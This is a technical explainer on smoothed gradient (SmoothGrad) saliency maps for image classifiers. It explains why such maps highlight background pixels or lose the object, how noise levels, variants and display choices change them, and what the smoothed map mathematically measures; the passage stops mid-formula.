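# Background pixels in smoothed gradient maps of image classifiers: how the maps are misread and how to test them

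## What is a smoothed gradient map, and what does it say about a pixel?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as gazelle, soup bowl or greyhound. Most classifiers today are neural networks with millions of weights learned from labelled photographs, and nobody can tell from the weights why a photograph received a particular label. Researchers therefore draw maps over the input image that colour the pixels to which the network's output responds most strongly. One such map, the smoothed gradient map, averages the response over many copies of the image, each with different random noise added, because the map of a single clean image tends to look like scattered specks.

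The coloured pixels sometimes lie in the background, such as the grass behind a gazelle or the wall behind a dog. A viewer may wrongly conclude that the network recognised the gazelle by the grass, or may dismiss the marks as clutter when the network does depend on the grass. Both mistakes are easy to make because of what the map measures, which follows from how software computes it.

### From pixels to class scores

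A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, amounts to 150,528 numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel. The network passes these numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. In many image networks that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit),

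$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z),$$

which leaves a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into zero.

The last layer produces one number for each class $c$, called the class score or logit and written $S_c(x)$, where $x$ is the whole image. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. A further step converts the scores into probabilities, but gradient maps usually use the class score instead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, does too. The practical reason is that the probability of "gazelle" can change because another class's score changed, even if the gazelle score stayed the same.

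### The gradient of one score

The gradient map collects the derivatives of one class score with respect to all the pixel values:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}.$$

A gradient map's entry for a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel's value changes very slightly and all other pixels stay fixed. An entry of 2 means raising the value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. A negative entry means slightly brightening the pixel lowers the score.

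Software computes all the entries in one backward pass through the network, from the score down to the pixels. At each ReLU, the gradient passes through if the unit's input was positive and becomes zero otherwise. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives an example with four units whose inputs are 1, 0, −1 and −10. Gradients of 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1 arrive from the layer above, and only the 0.4 passes through.

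This switching makes the raw map erratic. For example, a toy score might depend on two pixels $p$ and $q$ through one unit, $S = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3p - 2q - 1)$, with $q$ held at 0.5. At $p = 0.70$ the unit is on, the score is 0.2, and the gradients are 6 for $p$ and −4 for $q$. At $p = 0.66$ the unit is off, and the score and both gradients are 0. The score changes only slightly, but both pixels disappear from the map. A real network has many units that switch on and off like this.

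In *SmoothGrad* (2017), Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues observed the effect in a real network. They moved an image a tiny distance in a random direction. A person could not tell the end point from the start, and the network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely. The researchers concluded that a local average of the gradient would be more meaningful than its value at any one point.

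### The SmoothGrad procedure

SmoothGrad, the method they proposed, computes that average by sampling:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

In practice this takes five steps.

1. Fix the class $c$, usually the one the network chose for the clean image.
2. Make $n$ copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value of every copy.
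3. Run each copy through the network and compute the gradient of the score for the same class $c$.
4. Average the $n$ gradient maps pixel by pixel.
5. Turn the averages into a picture.

The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise, $\sigma$, as a share of the range between the image's lowest and highest pixel values. Smilkov and colleagues worked mainly with Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and recommended a noise level of 10 to 20 percent. For an image with values from 0 to 255, 10 percent means a standard deviation of 25.5, so about a third of values shift by more than 25 steps. Changing the noise level visibly changes the map, and the best level varied from image to image.

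Beyond 50 copies they saw little further change. This fits the fact that the random error of an average shrinks with the square root of $n$. At 50 copies the error is about a seventh of the spread of the individual gradients, and doubling the work to 100 copies only reduces it to a tenth. Bacha and George (2025) still used 10 percent noise and 50 copies in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*.

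Default settings differ between software libraries. PAIR's *Saliency Library*, from a research group at Google, defaults to 15 percent noise and 25 copies. Captum, a library for the PyTorch framework, defaults to 5 copies and a standard deviation of 1.0 in the input's own units. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a noise level of 100 percent.

The last step, drawing the map, also affects what a viewer sees. For ImageNet photographs, Smilkov and colleagues found that taking the absolute values of the gradients gave clearer pictures. Their explanation is that the sign depends on context. For example, a dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients, while a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones. They also capped the values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black. With absolute values,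 however, the viewer can no longer tell whether making a pixel brighter would raise or lower the gazelle score.

### Squares and variances

Two variants start from the same noisy gradients and combine them differently. Write $g_k$ for a pixel's gradient in copy $k$. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares, and VarGrad takes the variance:

$$\text{SmoothGrad-Squared} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} g_k^2, \qquad \text{VarGrad} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} g_k^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} g_k\Big)^2.$$

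VarGrad appears in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) call SmoothGrad-Squared an unpublished variant, but say it was the default in the open-source code for SmoothGrad.

The two formulas imply that SmoothGrad-Squared equals the square of the SmoothGrad value plus VarGrad. It therefore rewards pixels with a large average gradient and also pixels with an unstable one. Four noisy copies and two pixels are enough to show how far the results can diverge:

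| | Gradients in the four copies | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A | +3, −3, +3, −3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Pixel B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Pixel B is visible on the SmoothGrad map and pixel A is black. A scores far higher than B with the other two variants, and B is black with VarGrad. All three columns use the same network and the same noisy copies. The result also depends on when the software takes absolute values. A gets 3 if it takes them before averaging and 0 if it takes them afterwards, while B gets 1 either way.

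Pixel A is an example of a general rule. Suppose the class score contains the term $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$, which equals $3|z|$, where $z$ is the change in the pixel from its present value. Any change to the pixel then raises the score. Noise brightens the pixel in some copies and darkens it in others, so the gradients are +3 and −3, and they cancel in the average. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) derive the rule in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*. With noise that is symmetric around the image, the plain average keeps only the part of the function that changes sign when the change to the image is reversed. It loses the symmetric part, which includes $3|z|$. They prefer squared gradients for this reason.

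VarGrad has the opposite limitation. In *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) expanded it mathematically and found that it does not depend on the gradient itself, only on the higher derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. If a classifier's score were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, its VarGrad map would be entirely black, however large some of the weights were.

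The name under a published map doesn't identify which variant produced it. In MONAI, a medical imaging library, the SmoothGrad function by default squares the gradients, adds them up, takes the square root of the sum and divides by the number of copies. For the two pixels above, it returns 1.5 and 0.5, so A scores higher.

### Three meanings of "important"

If a smoothed gradient map colours the grass behind a cow, calling the grass "important" could mean three things. It could mean *sensitivity*, that the class score would change if the grass pixels changed slightly. It could mean *reliance*, that the prediction would change if other plausible content, such as sand, replaced the grass. Or it could mean *informativeness*, that grass is associated with the label "cow" in the data. Informativeness is a property of the photographs and their labels, so it doesn't depend on the network.

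*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) draws finer distinctions of this kind for statistics in general, based on what a value of zero would mean for each method. It classes gradient maps as measures of how a given function behaves near a given input. On this account, a zero in the map does not show that the network ignores the pixel, because the gradient can be zero at one image and large at another.

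A small example shows that a score can depend on pixels whose gradients are zero. Let $a$ and $b$ be the brightness of two patches of grass, and let the score be $S = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$. When both patches have brightness 1, the ReLU outputs 0, so the score is 1 and both gradients are zero. If dark soil with brightness 0 replaces both patches, the score falls to 0. The map is therefore black even though the network depends only on the grass. Smoothing at the recommended settings does not help here, because even at a noise level of 20 percent, the sum $a + b$ would have to fall from 2 to below 1, which is more than three standard deviations. Smilkov and colleagues knew of this problem, which is called saturation. Raskutti and colleagues found a form of it in a small network for handwritten digits, where the plain gradient maps of the most confidently recognised zeros were almost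 blank.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) gives an example of the reverse case. Its linear model contains the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, although neither input is statistically related to the quantity the model predicts. The gradients are 0.36 and −0.36, so a gradient map would mark both inputs. In the original data, the two inputs move together and the term cancels. The guide's permutation test shuffles one input on its own, which breaks the cancellation and lowers the model's performance, so the model appears to rely on that input. Replacing both values with those from another real example would keep the term near zero. The definition of reliance therefore has to require *plausible* replacements. For the same reason, *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for such measurements, ties every reliance figure to a particular way of intervening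 and distinguishes it from statistical dependence.

A pixel can also be informative about the label when the network does not use it. If most cows in a collection stand on grass, the grass is informative even if the network uses only the horns. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that a highlighted feature must at least be statistically associated with the label before anyone can use the map to diagnose a model or its data. A large gradient does not guarantee this association.

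A smoothed gradient map measures only how sensitive the classifier's output is to each pixel, averaged over noisy copies of the image. Showing that the network relies on a highlighted patch of grass, or that grass predicts cows, requires other evidence.

### Judging a map by eye

Smilkov and colleagues compared smoothed maps with raw ones by eye, as earlier work had done. They acknowledged that they had no ground truth, meaning an independent record of which pixels the network had used. One of their two criteria was visual coherence, which they illustrated with highlights that fall on the object and not the background. The other was discriminativity, which means, for example, that in a picture of a monkey and a spoon, the map for "monkey" should concentrate on the monkey. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad consistently more coherent than both the raw gradient and Integrated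 Gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. They also chose the recommended noise level by eye.

Visual coherence is a reasonable guide to whether a map is legible, but it doesn't test whether the map is faithful to the network, because it doesn't take the network into account. Two classifiers might both label a photograph "cow", one from the animal's shape and the other from the grass. Judged by visual coherence, both should have the same map, because the photograph and the cow's outline are the same. A correct map for the second classifier would highlight the grass and fail the test, while a map that wrongly highlighted the cow would pass. Discriminativity does compare two scores from one network, but it also assumes that the evidence for a class lies on the object.

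Networks of the second sort are easy to produce. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (*Feature salience*, 2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs after placing a translucent watermark on 80 percent of the dog pictures and 20 percent of the cat pictures. They measured success by the AUROC, the probability that the network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture; guessing gives 0.5. The networks reached 0.92 on new pictures with the same imbalance but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, so they had plainly used the watermark. If a map of such a network highlighted only the animal's face and ears, it would look right but hide the reason for the drop.

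The freedom to choose settings makes this worse. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that people are tempted to adjust a method until the explanation shows what they think it should. A user who expects to see the cow can try several noise levels and variants, then keep the map where the grass is dark.

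## Where have smoothed maps highlighted the background or lost the object?

Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* contains three photographs whose smoothed maps are hard to read. He ran them through VGG-16, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and drew each map for the highest-scoring class. The network classified a dog with a book as "greyhound" with a probability of 35 percent, correctly classified a bowl of ramen as "soup bowl" (50 percent), and misclassified an octopus on the ocean floor as "eel" (70 percent).

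The map for "greyhound" highlighted the dog, but also some areas around the book. The map for "soup bowl" highlighted the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks. Most of the highlights in the octopus map were on the animal, although the network had misidentified it, with higher confidence than in either of the other answers.

Chopsticks often lie next to soup and books have nothing to do with greyhounds, but these facts don't show whether VGG-16 used the chopsticks or the book. Molnar also tried Grad-CAM, a method that takes gradients at the network's last convolutional layer and produces a coarser map. For the greyhound, Grad-CAM highlighted only the area of the book. For the soup, it highlighted the eggs and the upper part of the bowl. So the network may have recognised the soup bowl from eggs and chopsticks, or from the shape of the bowl and some ingredients. Molnar concludes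 "We just do not know", since nobody has a record of what the network used. To find out whether the book mattered, someone would have to change the book in the image and run the network again.

### Plain and busy backgrounds

In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues looked through 200 random photographs and noticed that smoothing helped most when a uniform colour surrounded the object. They printed six examples. Smoothing greatly improved the maps for the three with uniform backgrounds and made little difference to the other three. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed on the three with uniform backgrounds but gave the sharpest maps for the other three.

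The researchers did not say how many of the 200 images fell into each group. They had no firm explanation for the difference, but suggested that noise may affect a network's sensitivity to some textures more than to others. If so, a bird against a clear sky will tend to get a cleaner map than a dog in undergrowth, even if the network uses the background equally little in both.

Astronomical images are close to the ideal case, with a bright object on a dark sky. Bhambra, Joachimi and Lahav (2021), in *Explaining deep learning of galaxy morphology with saliency mapping*, trained three convolutional networks on 61,578 galaxy images that Galaxy Zoo volunteers had classified. They made smoothed maps from 256 noisy copies of each image and averaged the maps of the three networks. For one galaxy, which they picked because its features are easy to see, the map for "bar" highlighted the straight band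 of stars across the centre, and the maps for "bulge" and "spiral arms" highlighted those features.

They also tested how well the highlights matched the lengths of the bars. A program removed the weaker pixels of each "bar" map until the remaining ones lay roughly along a line, and took the length of that line as the length of the bar. On 2,100 galaxies, these lengths had a correlation of 0.76 with volunteers' measurements. A network that they trained to predict the lengths directly reached only 0.59, perhaps because it had far fewer training images. The 0.76 correlation is good evidence that the highlights are about the right length, but weaker evidence that the networks relied on the bar, because a method that simply traced bright, elongated shapes might also do well.

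Even here some maps went wrong. For one tilted galaxy, the highlights covered the entire disc, and the program greatly overestimated the bar. Another map had two bright blobs with a gap at the bulge. Bhambra and colleagues say the gap appears because the bulge doesn't help the networks detect bars, since galaxies without bars have bulges too. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

A map can also lose the object by marking mainly its edge. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) compared several methods by eye on photographs. They found that raw gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad all tend to highlight an object's boundary more than its interior, and that SmoothGrad makes the boundaries noisy. Grad-CAM instead covered broad regions without following the outline. Their own method, FullGrad, adds in gradients from the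 network's intermediate layers, and they judged its maps to be sharper and better confined to the object. When a map outlines an animal but leaves the interior dark, readers can easily conclude that the network ignored the animal's coat, but the coat's pixels may just have small gradients individually.

### How much of the map lies on the object?

Two studies measured the problem in 2026. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn object outlines and computed the share of each map's total absolute value that lay inside the outline. The objects covered 18 percent of the image on average, so a map of random values would score 18 percent. The table gives the results for one convolutional network (ResNet-50), three transformers and one hybrid of the two (MobileViT-v2).

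| Network | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 44% | 46% | 58% |
| ViT-B/16 | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Swin-B | 29% | 37% | 39% |
| MaxViT-S | 28% | 38% | 44% |
| MobileViT-v2 | 46% | 44% | 55% |

With SmoothGrad, more than half of the map's total strength lay in the background for every network. The object can still be brighter than the background in such a map, because the background is much larger. For ResNet-50, the figures imply that an average object pixel was roughly four times as strong as an average background pixel, but the background covered four fifths of the picture, so its weaker pixels added up to more.

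Smoothing hardly changed the share for ResNet-50, raised it by eight to ten points for the three transformers, and slightly lowered it for the hybrid. VarGrad did as well as SmoothGrad or better, though part of its lead may come from its values being in squared units. Squaring makes a pixel twice as strong as its neighbour four times as strong, which concentrates the map on its strongest pixels.

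The same maps do much better on a more lenient test, which a map passes if its single strongest pixel lies inside a rectangle around the object. With ResNet-50, SmoothGrad passed for 97 percent of the images. Random points would pass for about 61 percent, because the rectangles are large and usually central. Nishankar and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the share of the map's total that lies inside the object's outline. Readers who see only the 97 percent figure can't tell that most of that total is off the object.

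The second study, *FedXCrop* (Saini and Manikandan, 2026), trained MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, to recognise diseases in crop leaves. It made smoothed maps for 380 test photographs, using 20 copies of each with 10 percent noise. On average, the leaf filled 60 percent of the picture and received 70 percent of the map's total, so an average background pixel was about two thirds as strong as an average leaf pixel. In 18 percent of the photographs, the strongest pixel was outside the leaf. In maps from four other versions of the network, trained on images divided among five simulated farms, the leaf received 72 to 74 percent of the total.

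Saini and Manikandan then picked out the six photographs in which the maps for one of these versions had the smallest share of their highlighting on the leaf, averaged across SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. Five of the six showed a small or narrow leaf, and SmoothGrad highlighted some of the background texture around it. They conclude that the maps are least reliable when the leaf fills little of the picture. But a small leaf would receive a small share even of a random map, which explains some of the result. The background highlights may also be partly right, because the network may have used the background. All the photographs come from PlantVillage, a collection with uniform backgrounds and consistent leaf positions, and the researchers warn that a network can exploit both as a shortcut.

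### Grids in the maps of vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches before processing it, and the grid of patches can appear in its smoothed maps. ViT-B/16, for example, cuts a 224-by-224 image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) shows SmoothGrad maps of vision transformers in which the grid is visible and the highlights spread diffusely across the picture.

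The grid comes partly from the first step of the network. If $p$ holds the 768 pixel values of one patch, the network computes the token as $t = Ep$ plus a constant, with the same matrix of weights $E$ for every patch. The gradient for the patch is then

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial p} = E^{\top}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial t}.$$

Every patch of the map is therefore a mixture of the same fixed patterns, the rows of $E$, and the mixture can change abruptly from one patch to the next. Adding noise to the image changes the mixture but not $E$. Averaging over noisy copies only averages the mixtures, so the grid can remain however many copies the software uses. Wróbel and colleagues also trace part of the pattern to attention. They object that the grid looks much the same for every image, so it explains little about any one prediction. They do not call it false, since $E$ and attention both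 contribute to what the network computes.

The proposed method, DAVE, rotates the noisy copies by up to 20 degrees and turns each map back before averaging. The grid stays fixed to the frame while the picture turns, so turning the maps back puts the grid at a different angle each time, and averaging blurs it away. DAVE also leaves out the part of the gradient that comes from changes in the attention weights and multiplies the result by the input. The final map is cleaner, but it no longer measures sensitivity as a plain gradient map does.

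The researchers measured the share of each map inside a rectangle around the object. For four transformers, DAVE put 79 to 83 percent there and SmoothGrad 56 to 71 percent. SmoothGrad came within two points of an unsmoothed map, the gradient multiplied by the input. Nishankar and colleagues, by contrast, found a ten-point gain for ViT-B/16. The two groups used different target regions, and their noise settings or versions of the network may also have differed, so it is not yet clear how much smoothing helps transformers' maps in general.

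### Too little noise, too much, and noise out of range

Smilkov and colleagues illustrated their recommended noise level with five photographs of gazelles. Smoothing at that level removed many of the raw gradient's specks but kept the animal's structure. Using more noisy copies can't make up for a badly chosen level, because it only brings the map closer to the average for that level.

The galaxy study is a rare case in which researchers chose the level by measurement instead of by eye. Bhambra and colleagues tried 10, 15, 20 and 25 percent on 1,050 galaxies, and 10 percent gave the closest match to the volunteers' bar lengths in all five versions of their procedure. This result is for galaxy bars and may not apply to other subjects, such as gazelles.

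Noise can blur an object by moving the highlights. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, studied a network that forecasts weather over France. They mapped how the predicted rain around Paris depended on high-altitude wind. At moderate noise the forecast error grew by less than 1 percent, but the centre of the highlights moved by 10 to 15 kilometres on average, or four to six points of the network's grid. Averaging such maps spreads each highlight over more pixels, making it fainter. For example, if a highlight of strength 10 lands on a different one of five neighbouring pixels in each of five copies, the average is five pixels of strength 2.

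Their explanation would also apply to many image classifiers. Convolutional networks often contain max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window and sends the gradient back to that value alone. Near an object's edge, a window can contain both object and background. If noise makes the background value the largest, the gradient goes to the background. However, the measurements come from a weather network, so highlights on photographs may not move as far.

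Noise can also produce pixel values that no photograph contains. Adding noise to a white pixel makes it brighter than white in about half of the copies. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, counted such values in 1,000 ImageNet photographs at a noise level of 20 percent. Every photograph had some, and on average 12.62 percent of the noisy pixel values were out of range. At this noise level, a mid-grey value leaves the range in only about 1 percent of copies, because it has to move by 2.5 standard deviations. Out-of-range values are therefore much more common in very bright or very dark areas, such as an overexposed sky or a black studio backdrop, than on a grey wall.

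AdaptGrad, the proposed alternative to SmoothGrad, adjusts the amount of noise to each pixel value. At the recommended setting, the standard deviation of the noise is the distance from the pixel value to the nearer end of the range, divided by about 2.24. On a scale from 0 to 255, a value of 128 gets a standard deviation of 57, a value of 230 gets 11, and pure white gets none. If pixel values were spread evenly over the range, about 1.4 percent of the noisy values would fall outside it, compared with 16 percent for SmoothGrad.

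Zhou and colleagues judged by eye that AdaptGrad's maps for VGG-16 have fewer specks and more detail. They also measured sparseness, which rises as a map concentrates on fewer pixels. For VGG-16 it was 0.542 for the raw gradient, 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.561 for AdaptGrad, and the order was the same for ResNet-50 and Inception v3. The differences are small, and a map concentrated on a patch of background would score just as well as one concentrated on the object. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of keeping pixels in range, because AdaptGrad also changes how much noise most pixels receive. The researchers call such measures indirect. They also say that AdaptGrad may leave more of the original gradient noise, because the nearer end of the range limits the added noise in both directions.

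### How display choices make or hide a highlight

Even when the network, the image and the noisy copies are fixed, the map's appearance depends on how the software turns gradients into colours. Suppose the gradients in a patch of grass alternate between +2 and −2 from pixel to pixel. In a signed display, the patch is a fine speckle that fades to neutral grey if the viewer shrinks the picture. With absolute values, it becomes an evenly lit patch of strength 2. Sarpong and Commey point out that if the software takes absolute values before averaging, the result is no longer the gradient of any smoothed version of the network.

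Whether signed or absolute values work better depends on the images and the purpose. Smilkov and colleagues preferred absolute values for photographs, but noted that signs are useful for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, so a positive gradient counts in favour of the class. Srinivas and Fleuret found something similar for FullGrad. They used its maps to choose which pixels to delete to turn an 8 into a 3. The relative score for "3" rose by an average of 12.9 with signed maps and 8.3 with absolute values, although the spread between images was larger than the difference between these averages. In their tests with colour photographs, absolute values did better.

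Capping the brightest pixels matters just as much. Suppose one pixel has a value of 100, the object's pixels have values around 5 and the background's around 2. If the software scales the colours to the maximum, the object appears at 5 percent brightness and the background at 2 percent, and both look black. A cap at the 99th percentile gives the strongest 500 or so pixels of a 224-by-224 map the same colour. If that cap is 6, the object rises to 83 percent brightness and the background to 33 percent. The background would now look highlighted, although the gradients have not changed.

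Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value before drawing the map. This makes sense for a simple weighted sum, where weight times value is exactly what a pixel contributes to the score. But Smilkov and colleagues warn that any pixel with the value 0 then disappears. If 0 stands for black, the map would never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier recognised it correctly. Multiplication can also copy an edge from the photograph into a map that has no edge there, which makes the map look sharper than the gradients are.

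Which pixels disappear depends on how the software codes colours. Many ImageNet networks take inputs with the average colour subtracted, so black becomes about −2 and mid-grey becomes 0. With that coding the black ball would be visible again, but a grey road behind it could vanish. Bhambra and colleagues considered multiplying their galaxy maps by the image because this should favour the bright bar over the dark sky. In every version they compared with the volunteers' measurements, the maps did better without multiplication.

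## Does a smoothed map still explain the original network?

The network classifies the clean image, but a smoothed map averages gradients computed on noisy copies of it. Averaging removes the differences between these gradients, which is harmless unless those differences reflect how the network computes its score. In that case, the map leaves out part of the computation it is meant to explain.

### The fluctuation hypothesis

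In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues proposed that the specks in a raw map come from "essentially meaningless local variations" in the derivatives. Ordinary training gives no reason to expect gradients to vary smoothly from one image to the next.

Their evidence was the experiment in which they changed a photograph linearly towards a copy with imperceptible noise (standard deviation 0.01) and followed one pixel. At each step they divided the pixel's red, green and blue derivatives by the largest entry in the whole gradient map. Without this step, the derivatives could have fluctuated a lot in relative terms and still been too small to see on any map. The ratios changed considerably, so the fluctuations were large enough to see.

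This is good evidence that gradients fluctuate, but it doesn't show that the fluctuations are meaningless. Smilkov and colleagues called their explanation a conjecture and acknowledged that the scattered pixels might instead be central to the network's decision.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the experiment covered a noise level of only about 1 percent, whereas the recommended level for smoothing is 10 to 20 percent. Fluctuations within 1 percent justify averaging over a region of roughly that size, but a region ten or twenty times wider can also contain real changes in how the network responds. Bacha and George still used the argument from small fluctuations in 2025 as their reason for smoothing.

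### The gradient of a blurred score

What the average describes is a matter of mathematics. Define the blurred score of an image as the average score of all its noisy copies:

$$\tilde S_c(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[S_c(x+\varepsilon)\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

With only two copies, the blurred score would be $\tfrac12 S_c(x+\varepsilon_1) + \tfrac12 S_c(x+\varepsilon_2)$, and its slope would be the average of the two slopes. The same holds for any number of copies and, under mild conditions, for the full average:

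$$\nabla \tilde S_c(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\nabla S_c(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side. With enough copies, the signed SmoothGrad map is therefore an exact gradient map of the blurred score instead of the original one. Sarpong and Commey's main condition for this is that the gradient grows no faster than a polynomial. A network made of weighted sums, ReLUs and max pooling meets this condition because it has finitely many linear pieces, so its gradient is bounded.

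*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) derives the same result from the theory of mollification, a standard way of smoothing a rough function by averaging it over a neighbourhood. In this derivation, the noise level determines which blurred function the map describes, while the number of copies affects only the precision. The paper also constructs four alternatives to Gaussian noise, each defining a different blurred network and therefore a different map.

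A smoothed map is not guaranteed to be a true gradient map if the software takes absolute values before averaging. In a true gradient map, adding up the slopes along any route from one image to another gives the difference between their scores. Suppose the score is $S = pq$ for two pixels, and compare two routes from $p = 0, q = 0$ to $p = 1, q = 0.5$. The slopes are $q$ for the first pixel and $p$ for the second. Noise doesn't change their signed averages, so both routes give the correct difference of 0.5.

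Taking absolute values before averaging stops positive and negative noise from cancelling, so with $\sigma = 0.2$ a slope of 0 becomes 0.16. Changing $p$ first now gives a total of 0.66, and changing $q$ first gives 0.58. No score can differ by both amounts between the same two images, so this map is not the gradient of any network, blurred or not. SmoothGrad-Squared fails the same test. Taking absolute values after averaging is less harmful, because the map shows the size of a true gradient and loses only the sign.

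### Two examples with 20 percent noise

Blurring can change which pixels rank highest. Let $x_o$ be the brightness of an object pixel and $x_b$ that of a background pixel, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the score be

$$f = x_o + 10\,\max(0,\; x_b - 0.2).$$

If the background pixel is black, $x_b = 0$ and the ReLU unit is off, so the raw gradient is 1 for the object and 0 for the background. With $\sigma = 0.2$, noise raises the background pixel above 0.2 in 15.9 percent of copies, where its gradient is 10. The smoothed gradient is therefore 1 for the object and about 1.59 for the background. This ranks the background pixel above the object, although the pixel contributes nothing to this image's score and brightening it slightly would not change the score.

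The ranking depends on the noise level:

| Noise level | Copies in which the unit is on | Smoothed slope, background | Smoothed slope, object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.003% | 0.00 | 1 |
| 10% | 2.3% | 0.23 | 1 |
| 15% | 9.1% | 0.91 | 1 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 1.59 | 1 |

The ranking reverses at a noise level of about 15.6 percent, which is within the range recommended in 2017, so two people could both follow that advice and publish opposite rankings. At 20 percent noise, only about eight of 50 noisy copies would produce the background highlight.

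Smoothing can also make an object fade. Suppose the score has a slope of 1 with respect to an object pixel while the pixel stays within 0.05 of its present value, and a slope of 0 outside that window. Two ReLU units can produce this response as $\mathrm{ReLU}(z + 0.05) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 0.05)$, where $z$ is the change in the pixel. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the pixel stays inside the window in only 19.7 percent of noisy copies, so smoothing reduces its slope from 1 to about 0.20. A background pixel with a constant slope of 0.3 is unaffected by smoothing, so its slope is now larger than the object pixel's.

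In this second case, the smoothed map ranks the two pixels correctly for large changes. Changing the object pixel can never move the score by more than 0.05 in either direction, while changing the background pixel by 0.5 would move it by 0.15. For tiny changes, the raw map's ranking is correct.

Both examples give each unit a single pixel, but real units combine many, and the effect of noise depends on how they combine them. If a unit averages 100 pixels, the independent noise largely cancels and its standard deviation drops from 0.2 to 0.02. A threshold 0.2 away is then ten standard deviations off, so the unit almost never switches on. If a unit responds to the difference between two neighbouring pixels, the standard deviation rises to 0.28 and the unit crosses the same threshold in 24 percent of copies. Inactive units that detect fine texture are therefore more likely to create these highlights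 than units that detect broad areas of brightness.

### Higher derivatives and straight-line fits

Seo and colleagues concluded in 2018 that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth, which seems to contradict the blurred-score result. They expanded the average as a series. For a single pixel with raw gradient $g$, it reads

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(x+\varepsilon)\big] = g(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,g''(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8}\,g''''(x) + \dots$$

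The average gradient over noisy copies of an image can be written as a Taylor series around the original image. The odd terms vanish because the noise is symmetric, which leaves the raw gradient plus its even-order derivatives. None of these terms looked like a smoothed gradient, so the researchers concluded that no smoothing takes place.

The terms still add up to smoothing. Suppose the gradient ripples as the pixel gets brighter, $g(x) = \sin(kx)$. Differentiating twice multiplies it by $-k^2$, and the series sums to $e^{-\sigma^2 k^2/2}\sin(kx)$, which is the same ripple with a smaller height. At $\sigma = 0.2$, a ripple that repeats every 0.5 units of brightness keeps 4 percent of its height, and one that repeats every 2 units keeps 82 percent. The series therefore reduces fast fluctuations much more than slow ones, as blurring does.

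The series also requires a smooth score, which ReLU networks don't have. Seo and colleagues acknowledged this and cited proofs that neural networks can approximate any smooth function, but those proofs don't make a given ReLU network smooth. In the first example above, all derivatives of the background response are zero at $x_b = 0$, so the series would give a smoothed slope of 0, when the true value is 1.59. Seo and colleagues also noted that nobody can compute the series for a real network, so they had no experiment to test it. The observation that a smoothed map depends on higher derivatives of the score as well as on its slope is still useful.

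Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, found a way to describe the same map without gradients. They started from LIME, a popular method that changes an input many times, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model to them. Their variant, C-LIME, adds Gaussian noise to the input and fits a linear model by least squares. They proved that C-LIME and signed SmoothGrad converge to the same map if both use the same noise. For pixel $i$, the entry is

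$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(S_c(a),\, a_i\big)}{\sigma^2},$$

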